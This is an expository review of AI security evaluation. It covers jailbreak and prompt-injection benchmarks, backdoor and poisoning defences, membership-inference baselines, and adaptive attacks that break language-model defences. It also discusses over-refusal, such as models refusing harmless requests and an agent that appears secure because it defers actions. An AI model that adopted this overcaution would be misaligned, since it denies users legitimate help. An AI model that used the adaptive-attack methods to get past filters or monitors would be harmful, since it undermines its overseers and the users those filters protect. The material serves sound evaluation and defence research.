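Scores from the two suites are not comparable. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack, had an ASR of 3% in JailbreakBench and 31.8% in HarmBench against the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for GCG mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench also stops answers after 150 tokens, compared with 512 in HarmBench.

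Researchers still use both suites, though not always for ranking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends HarmBench especially for repeated rounds of safety training. Mazeika and colleagues had already trained a model this way, using GCG attacks that kept adapting to it. This defence reduced GCG's ASR to 5.9% but helped less against attacks that work differently.

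### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user task with an injected task. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker who controls some of the file's text wants the agent to send money elsewhere.

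The agent works through the user's request by calling tools, which read and change the simulated accounts, and at some point it reads the attacker's text. When the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money left the account and who received it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the suite also checks whether an agent can carry out the injected task when a user openly asks for it. If it can't, a failed attack may show only that the agent lacks the skill.

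The suite reports three figures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack (utility), the share completed under attack, and the share of injected tasks completed (the attack success rate, or ASR). If an agent pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker, the run counts towards both the second and third figures.

AgentDojo began with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests and is still in regular use. *AutoDojo* builds on it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a defence, used version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs of tasks. Because 560 of them are in the workspace, an average over all pairs mostly describes office work. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used the same version but only 130 pairs for its main test. Readers therefore need to know which pairs an AgentDojo score covers.

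Checking outcomes by program avoids arguments about what an answer means, but it can miss attacks that nearly succeed. If the agent tries to make the attacker's transfer but gets the amount wrong, the strict check records a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* therefore reports a second, relaxed figure that includes such attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a flaw in the test cases. In some, the attacker's text replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the details of the bill. No agent could then complete the task, however good its defence, so the measured utility under attack is too low.

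### The MLCommons benchmark and the resilience gap

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared benchmarks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) presented version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than in ordinary use.

The test starts with 1,200 prompts from an existing MLCommons safety benchmark, covering twelve hazards such as violent crime and privacy. The system answers them as they stand, and a judge labels each answer as violating or non-violating. An attack generator then rewrites every prompt with every attack method in its collection, and the same judge labels the new answers. If V is the share of violating answers, the safety score is S = 1 − V, and

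resilience gap = S(ordinary prompts) − S(attacked prompts)

The first results cover 39 text models. The table gives their average scores for three of the hazards and for all twelve.

| Hazard | Safe answers to ordinary prompts | Safe answers under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 points |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 points |
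| All twelve | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 points |

The gap for hate is 88.90 − 63.19 = 25.71. Sexual content has by far the smallest gap but also the lowest safety score both before and after the attack. Its gap is small because the models already gave many violating answers without an attack, so a small gap is a good sign only if the score before the attack is high.

The gap also depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary prompts safely, and ten attack methods reduce this to 60% on average, for a gap of 20 points. If the testers add ten methods that have no effect, the average under attack rises to 70% and the gap halves, although the model is as vulnerable as before. Goel and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their two most effective methods had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, but all counted equally. RobustBench avoids the problem because it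 does not average over attacks. Goel and colleagues say their grades do not measure risk, since a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

MLCommons converts the scores into five grades by comparing each system's violating answers with those of a reference model. The thresholds on the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply that the reference model gave violating answers to about 15.4% of ordinary prompts. The average scores fall in the "Good" range before the attacks and the "Fair" range after them. Under attack, 29 of the 39 systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept theirs. Five models that also accept images had a larger average gap of 25.27 points, but they were tested with only two attack methods.

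These results are hard for outsiders to check. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights, withheld the models' names, and did not publish the attacks or identify the papers they came from. Goel and colleagues argue that publication would help people misuse the models and compromise the benchmark. They described the attacks privately to the systems' owners. They concede that their judge is not accurate enough for a final version, as it marked 17.1% of violating answers as acceptable in a trial.

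MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised version 1.0, with public rankings, for the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published version 0.7, which it described as not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, published no scores because they had not yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. They instead classified single-message attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category. Future versions could sample evenly from these categories, so that a better score would be less likely to come from a change in the mix of attacks. In June 2026 the MLCommons website still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft.

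### Measuring usefulness

A program that refused every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and an agent that never used its tools would have an ASR of zero on AgentDojo. A suite therefore also has to measure how much a defence reduces the system's usefulness to ordinary users.

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and the harmless one asks about businesses that have misused donations. A defence that reacts only to suspicious words will refuse both. In 2024 Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests, while Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Some of Llama 2's resistance to attacks may therefore have come from a general reluctance to answer. The maintainers flag only entries that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests, so Llama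 2 would not be flagged. Chao and colleagues call this test a quick sanity check and recommend also running fuller tests of usefulness.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, last updated in September 2025, gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score. Experts wrote its 500 public attack prompts about topics such as weapons and terrorism, each with a harmless counterpart. The risk score is the average percentage of a checklist of dangerous details that a model's answers contain. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score in the main table, at 12.96, but refused 21.07% of harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.01 and refused 7.42%. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1 scored 74.39 and refused 0.49%. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone, but many users would reasonably prefer o3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these figures.

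For agents, the loss of usefulness can be much larger than the gain in security. *AutoDojo* reports a test of PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the ASR of AgentDojo's static attack from below 10% to 0.0%, but it also reduced utility without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Not every defence has this effect. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o completed 60.87% of user tasks under attack with no defence, 32.02% with a detector, and 69.91% when the system repeated the user's request.

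An agent may also look secure because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under the default system prompt. In the logs, it often put off financial actions when the user's instructions were incomplete, so it may not have recognised the attacks. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

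AgentDojo may reward too much caution, since an agent can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. Real documents often contain instructions that the user wants followed. AgentDyn, a newer suite that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties.

Usefulness scores can be wrong too. *SecOPD* includes a manual check of 46 mathematics problems that a model solved before the defence and apparently got wrong afterwards. In 20 cases the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer, which is a real side effect. But 12 answers were correct, and the scoring program failed to recognise them. Only four contained reasoning errors.

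### How test suites age

A published suite tends to become easier over time, even if models do not become more robust in general. One reason is that its prompts end up in training data. Chao and colleagues offered their stored jailbreaks as training material from the start, and using HarmBench for safety training has the same effect. Training on known attacks can make a model safer, but the suite then partly measures memorisation. HarmBench bans tuning with its test prompts, but outsiders rarely see what a developer trained on, so the ban relies on trust. These practices make contamination likely, but they do not show how much it has raised any particular score. Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private to guard against contamination. The ordinary prompts in MLCommons' version 0.5 come from a public practice set, so its baseline lacks this protection.

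Developers also patch attacks that become well known. JailbreakBench's first results included a template that had been popular on a public website. It worked on 90% of goals against Vicuna and on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably blocked it. The more recent *AutoDojo* generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed list. Its attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the PIGuard filter, more often than the static attack did with no filter. The static attack's low score had therefore overstated the model's resistance to prompt injection.

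Some of the recent gains in robustness are real. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the researcher Xander Davies attributes them mainly to developers' effort and investment, and only slightly to models becoming more capable. But results on a fixed suite don't show whether a developer has built broad safeguards or only blocked the attacks in the suite.

Test suites eventually become saturated, meaning that scores reach the end of the scale and no longer separate the best systems. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page, part of a database of test results, marks the suite as saturated. The best systems may still differ widely. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

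*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that fixed tasks and ready-made attack templates give a false sense of security. Each remedy has a drawback. Secret prompts remain useful as tests for longer, but readers can't check them for mistakes like AgentDojo's overwritten bills. Newly generated attacks are harder to train against, but two teams that generate their own won't be running the same test unless they share those attacks.

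## Checking a benchmark against simple baselines: poisoning, backdoors and privacy

A baseline is a simple comparison that gives the score to expect when the effect under study is absent. One example is AgentDojo's check that an agent can do the injected task at all. Baselines usually take little effort to run, but researchers often skip them. This misled researchers across whole lines of work on attacks that alter training data and attacks that extract private information.

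### Poisoning attacks under common settings

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a classifier mislabel one particular picture, such as a photograph of an aeroplane that the attacker wants labelled as a frog. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The model otherwise behaves normally.

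By 2020 several papers had reported high success rates for poisoning, each in its own setting. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of these attacks as faithfully as they could and ran 100 trials of each. Two, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, target single images, and the other two plant backdoors. In settings close to the original, the four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials.

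They then changed one part of the set-up at a time. With a more common training algorithm and random flips and crops of the training pictures, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. Feature Collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. These changes are ordinary conditions rather than defences, since developers flip and crop their training pictures to improve accuracy and attackers can rarely count on one exact photograph.

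Finally, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same settings, with randomly chosen targets and a limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel value. In one version, the victim trains only the last layer of a network already trained on clean data, using 2,500 new pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the victim trains a whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000. The table gives the share of trials in which each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

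| Attack | Close to original setting | Last layer only, attacker knows the network | Last layer only, attacker does not know it | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not rebuilt | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
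| Witches' Brew | not rebuilt | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

The table has no row for an unpoisoned classifier, but we can roughly estimate its result. A clean CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy mislabels 6% of pictures. If it spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, a picture has about a 0.7% chance of getting any particular wrong label. Convex Polytope's 0.67% is therefore about what an attacker could expect without poisoning the data.

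Witches' Brew shows that poisoning can still work against a network trained from scratch. The best attack depends on the setting. Bullseye Polytope scored only 2.33% against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, it scored 44%, while Witches' Brew scored 32%.

Papers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while varying the dataset size, and found that Feature Collision did better than Convex Polytope at some sizes and worse at others. A benchmark therefore has to fix the number of training examples as well as the share the attacker may poison.

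### Backdoor defences and clean models

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences into one codebase. It reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four image datasets, four networks and five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. As simple baselines, it also runs every attack with no defence and includes plain fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images, as one of the defences. Anyone can download the poisoned data and the models.

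The benchmark reports accuracy on clean pictures and the attack success rate (ASR), which here is the share of pictures with a trigger that get the attacker's label. It also combines the two in a "defence effectiveness rate":

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and a useless program can score higher. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered pictures, and the model labels 93% of clean ones correctly. If a defence replaces the model with a program that gives every picture the same label, though not the attacker's, the ASR drops to zero. With ten classes, accuracy drops to 10%, so the program scores (0.95 − 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.56. On a dataset with 200 classes, where the original model is right 58% of the time, the same program scores 0.69. A middling DER may therefore mean very little, and readers should look at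 the ASR and the accuracy separately.

Old attacks also make useful baselines. Wu and colleagues found that most defences still did poorly against Blended, an attack from 2017. Results also depend on the poisoning ratio, and not always in the expected direction. The defence ABL tries to pick out poisoned pictures early in training. Against one attack, the 500 pictures it picked were all clean when 5% of the data was poisoned but all poisoned when 10% was, so testing only at 10% would have made ABL look successful.

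Later work on the same benchmark used an unpoisoned model as a control. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took models that defences had apparently cleaned and briefly retrained them on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned, and its ASR rose by about 82 points on average in models treated with one leading defence and 85 in models treated with another. A model that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the retraining was not simply teaching models a new backdoor, and the defences must have left traces of the old one.

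The control also revealed a flaw in the team's second attack, which was meant to reactivate the backdoor without changing the model. The first version fooled the clean model as well, so it was probably acting as an ordinary evasion attack. The team changed it to penalise success on a stand-in for the clean model.

Running a defence when there is no attack is just as useful. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. On CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD reduced the ASR to 0.0% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, but it did so by breaking the classifier almost completely. With no poisoned data, it left the classifiers with an average accuracy of 3.6%.

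The results also varied greatly between datasets. With Metasift, a defence that looks for clean examples in the training data, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6%, even without an attack. On the much larger ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence that stopped the backdoors and kept the classifier useful. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably underestimated several of the defences.

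### Membership inference without the model

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Attackers can use it to violate privacy, and researchers have also proposed using it to detect copyrighted text in training data and to check whether a model has "unlearned" something.

To test such an attack, researchers collect examples that were in the training data (members) and examples that were not (non-members). The attack gives each example a score, often based on how well the model predicts it, and labels it a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it labels correctly, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Random guessing gives equal rates. An attack with a high TPR at a low FPR can identify many members while mislabelling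 few non-members.

The test works if chance alone decides which examples are members of the training set. Researchers who train their own model can ensure this by training on a random half of a dataset. Developers of large language models rarely release a matching set of unused data, so researchers have often collected the non-members afterwards. These non-members can differ from the members in ways unrelated to the model.

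*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests for this with "blind" attacks, which never query the model. Its clearest case is WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia pages about events. The members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 or later. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

| Method on WikiMIA | Uses the model? | Members identified |
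|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 5% |
| Best published attack | Yes | 43.2% |
| Checking whether every date in the text is before 2023 | No | 52.3% |
| Classifier that looks only at which words occur | No | 94.7% |

The blind attack that looks for dates scored higher than the published attack's 43.2% on WikiMIA, and the blind word classifier found almost every member. An attack could therefore score 43.2% just by picking up signs of a text's age, so readers can't conclude from that score alone that language models leak a lot about their training data. The published attack may still have learned something from the model, but we can't tell from WikiMIA whether it did.

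Das and colleagues' blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove differences between members and non-members. One dataset contained books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with members and non-members published in the same period. But the library had changed the format of the notice at the front of its files, including the ending of a web link. A blind attack that used such details identified 55.1% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the best published attack. Without the notices, the blind attack still identified 16.6%. On another dataset, of scientific papers from two consecutive months, the blind attack identified 2.7% and the best published attack 2.5%, so the size of the problem varies a lot between datasets.

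*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reproduces the effect in simulations where the researchers control the data. Attacks looked stronger when the non-members came from a shifted distribution than when they came from the members' distribution.

### Privacy of the most exposed examples

Random splits solve this problem, but a fair test can still hide serious leaks if it averages over everyone in the data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. But in a test on 50,000 records, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks almost perfect, and it would look even better with more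 records.

Real models have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues measured the risk to each picture in CIFAR-10 using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of members across the whole dataset. For the most exposed picture, the attack correctly identified 99.9% of the models that had been trained on it. The most exposed pictures tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

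Few researchers have the compute to train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", examples chosen to be about as exposed as the worst case in the real data, and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. Attacking the 500 most exposed real pictures would not have been enough, because exposure falls off quickly and the combined true positive rate on those pictures was only 63%. For an ordinary classifier, pictures with random wrong labels came close to the worst case.

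They applied this test to five defences that offer no mathematical guarantee, using stronger attacks where a defence required them. The measured leaks were from two to more than 50 times as large as in a test on ordinary pictures. The ranking of the defences also changed. DFKD, which trains its final model only on synthetic pictures, had looked like the most private of the five but was the second-worst in this test, with a TPR of 72.2%.

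The right canaries depend on the defence. SELENA, for example, trains its final model on the answers of other models, and for each picture it uses only models that were not trained on it. The attack's TPR on mislabelled canaries was 13.8%. This rose to 52.7% when a correctly labelled copy of the canary could also be in the training data, because the wrong label can leak through the answers for the copy. CIFAR-10 does contain mislabelled or ambiguous pictures with near-duplicates.

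Aerni and colleagues then compared the five defences with DP-SGD, the standard training method for differential privacy. DP-SGD limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds random noise. Its guarantee depends on a number ε. Leaving aside a tiny allowance for failure,

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR

With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no attack can have a TPR above about 0.27%. Such a strong guarantee usually reduces accuracy a lot. The papers behind the five defences had compared them with versions of DP-SGD that were at most 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, which made the new defences look like a better compromise.

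Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using recent improvements and much less noise. One version reached 91% accuracy. Its ε was above 10⁸, too high for the formula to guarantee any privacy, but it still resisted attacks. Attacks on defences of similar accuracy had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high. Another version, with 88% accuracy, was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the most private of the five defences, and leaked a tenth as much.

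The comparison covers only one dataset, and DP-SGD was not better at every level of accuracy. DFKD and SELENA reached about 92% to 93%, and DP-SGD also leaked badly when tuned to reach about 92%. Some of the leakage may be unavoidable at that accuracy, since a model may have to memorise rare pictures to classify similar ones correctly.

### Controls to include in a benchmark

A benchmark of attacks and defences should include four controls:

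- **An undefended model.** A defence deserves no credit for stopping an attack that fails without it. Testers should also run each defence on a model that nobody has attacked, to see what it costs.
- **An attack that ignores the model.** If it scores above chance, the test data give away part of the answer, and only the margin above this score can count as evidence of a leak.
- **Equal tuning effort.** Abad and colleagues recommend default settings for every defence in a comparison, or the same amount of tuning for each. The standard method should get as much care as the new one.
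- **Worst-case examples.** A privacy test should report the risk to the most exposed examples alongside any average, with canaries suited to each defence.

*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) released tools that run the blind check on images, video and audio, and used random splits to test its own attack. It measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. On one set of photographs, the blind classifier reached 99.1%, while the best published attack reached 94.2%. On WikiMIA-hard, a newer text dataset, the published attack scored higher than the blind classifier, 64.0% to 57.7%, so it may have used some information from the model.

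A dataset can pass one blind check and fail another, since a blind attack may fail only because it is too weak. Emelyanov and colleagues found almost no difference between members and non-members in LAION-MI, a set of captioned images. At an FPR of 1%, their check had a TPR of 1.11%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Das and colleagues had reached 8.9% on the same dataset from the captions, because machine translation had left traces in those of the non-members.

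*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different version of the check, running the same attack on a second model that was trained on none of the examples. Any success on the second model must come from differences in the data, so the paper counts only the extra accuracy the attack achieves on the real target.

These controls are much harder to apply to the largest language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training a second, clean model for comparison can cost millions of dollars. It also becomes unclear what counts as a member of the training data, because a model can learn the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews without seeing the book. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models with a known random split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile,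 a public text collection with an official test set. But the Pile is too small to train a state-of-the-art language model, so results from it may not carry over to the models that people use.

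## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

Simple baselines can expose a misleading score, but a tester needs an adaptive attack to find out whether a defence would survive an attacker who has studied it. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against that specific defence.

### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot establish robustness

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks written without considering the defence being tested. In the prompt injection suite AgentDojo, the usual static attack puts every injected task into the same hand-written template. A filter that recognises this template would stop hundreds of test cases, even if it missed the same instructions in any other wording.

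*AutoDojo* rewrites injections after seeing which ones succeed. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard reduced the static attack's success rate to 0.0%, but rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of test cases. With another filter, DataFilter, rewriting the attacks raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

A static attack's low success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The static attack worked in 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a defence that did nothing would have looked almost perfect.

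Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to refute the claim that a defence is robust, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. No list of failed attacks can show this, even if the attacks were adaptive. But an adaptive evaluation can show that a determined attempt to break the defence failed, and readers can judge how determined the attempt was.

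### How an adaptive evaluation works

A tester starts by studying the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for 13 image defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, then went through the defence's source code. Complicated defences often depended on only one or two of their parts, and an attack on those parts could be simpler and stronger than an attack on everything at once.

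Next, the tester chooses an objective, which is the number that the attack program tries to increase. Increasing the classifier's error, the obvious objective, may not be enough to defeat the defence. For example, some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and it may catch pictures designed only to increase that error. Tramèr and colleagues got past many detectors by searching for pictures whose internal representation in the network resembled that of an ordinary picture from another class. They also found that many designers had tested their own defences with objectives that measured success poorly. Even a picture that achieved the highest possible value might not have fooled the classifier.

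The search needs many steps. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

Finally, the tester checks that the attacks counted as successful really worked. For pictures, this mostly means confirming that every change stays within the limit in the defence's own threat model. For language models it is harder, because the judge may have counted an attack as successful when it failed against the model.

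### The record from 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images and evaded all ten (recounted in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026).

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Adaptive attacks reduced six of the seven to a robust accuracy of between 0% and 9%, and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences were versions of adversarial training. The better known of these kept an accuracy of 47%, and the attacks did not refute its designers' claims. Since strong adaptive attacks do not break every defence, surviving them is some evidence of robustness.

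According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They studied 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, and circumvented every one with existing techniques. Most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline model. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

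Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 can't be used to estimate how many defences would fail in general. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and they contacted all the designers. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models largely ignored this history. Designers tested their defences on lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran general-purpose attacks with limited compute and without adapting them to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of them at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 such defences.

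All of their attacks repeat one loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising ones and uses them to write better ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for language models and used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a second language model to write attacks, with rewards that depend on how the defended system responds. Each test case received 32 sessions of five attempts.
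- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite some of them, with up to 800 queries to the target per case. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a bare pass or fail gives the search too little guidance.
- **Human red-teaming**, in which people try to break a system by hand, took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was running.

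The table shows results for eight defences against prompt injection. Each rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The adaptive rates come from the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases. For the first two defences, Nasr and colleagues report static rates "as low as 1%", though the rate varied a lot between models. MetaSecAlign's designers reported its static rate. The other five rows are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

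| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a classifier | 15% | 90% |
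| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning broke the other four defences. On HarmBench, it succeeded against RPO, an optimised system prompt, in 98% of cases, and against Circuit Breakers, a training method, in 100%. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. Data Sentinel hides a secret in a test prompt to detect tampering, and its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attack evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

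Some of these attacks could have produced false successes. The reward for attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers included the score from HarmBench's judge, a practice that JailbreakBench forbids. The attacker used against StruQ at one point learned to raise its score with repetitive inputs that revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

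### Human attackers and automated search

The contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contest participant succeeded in each.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have succeeded more often. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. This suggests that the search was about as good as a skilled individual and clearly worse than a crowd.

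Most individual submissions in the contest failed. On GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The participants and their effort could easily have differed between challenges, so these rates are a poor measure of how much a defence helps.

### Cost, comparability and omitted defences

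Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with large computing resources. One could object that almost any defence will fail against an attacker with enough computing power, but they say they are not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure.

The effort an attack takes still matters to a company choosing a defence, because a filter that makes each attack a hundred times as hard could be worth having even if it eventually fails. The study contains one rough indicator of effort. For every pairing of a model with a defence, the median number of queries before the search's first success was between 13 and 110, far below the limit of 800, so most successes did not take an enormous number of tries. These figures exclude the cases that the search never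 solved and the cost of running the models that write and grade the attacks.

The attacker's level of access is a bigger concern. The search used against the filters received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which someone sending a malicious email to a stranger's assistant would not. *AutoDojo* assumes a much weaker attacker, who learns only whether the injection succeeded and has six rounds to improve it. Attacks on PIGuard then succeeded 28.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 71% in the stronger test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and test cases differ, so access may explain only part of the gap.

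Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks differ. They also chose whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to work against each defence. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard therefore do not show that PIGuard is better.

Attack success also depends on the underlying model. The static rate of about 1% for the two prompting defences is near the low end of a wide range. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 28% for Spotlighting and 21% for Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 30% for no defence, so neither helped much even against the static attack. With GPT-5 Mini, the static rate was 0% with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore have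 given this model some protection. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would overcome it, but they did not test this.

These objections weaken any ranking of defences based on the study, but not its main conclusion. The designers had claimed that attacks on their defences rarely work, and a high success rate in a comparable setting contradicts that claim regardless of the results for other defences. The study also shows that the success rate of static attacks is a poor predictor of the success rate of adaptive ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against MELON and 15% against Protect AI, but adaptive attacks succeeded 89% and 90% of the time.

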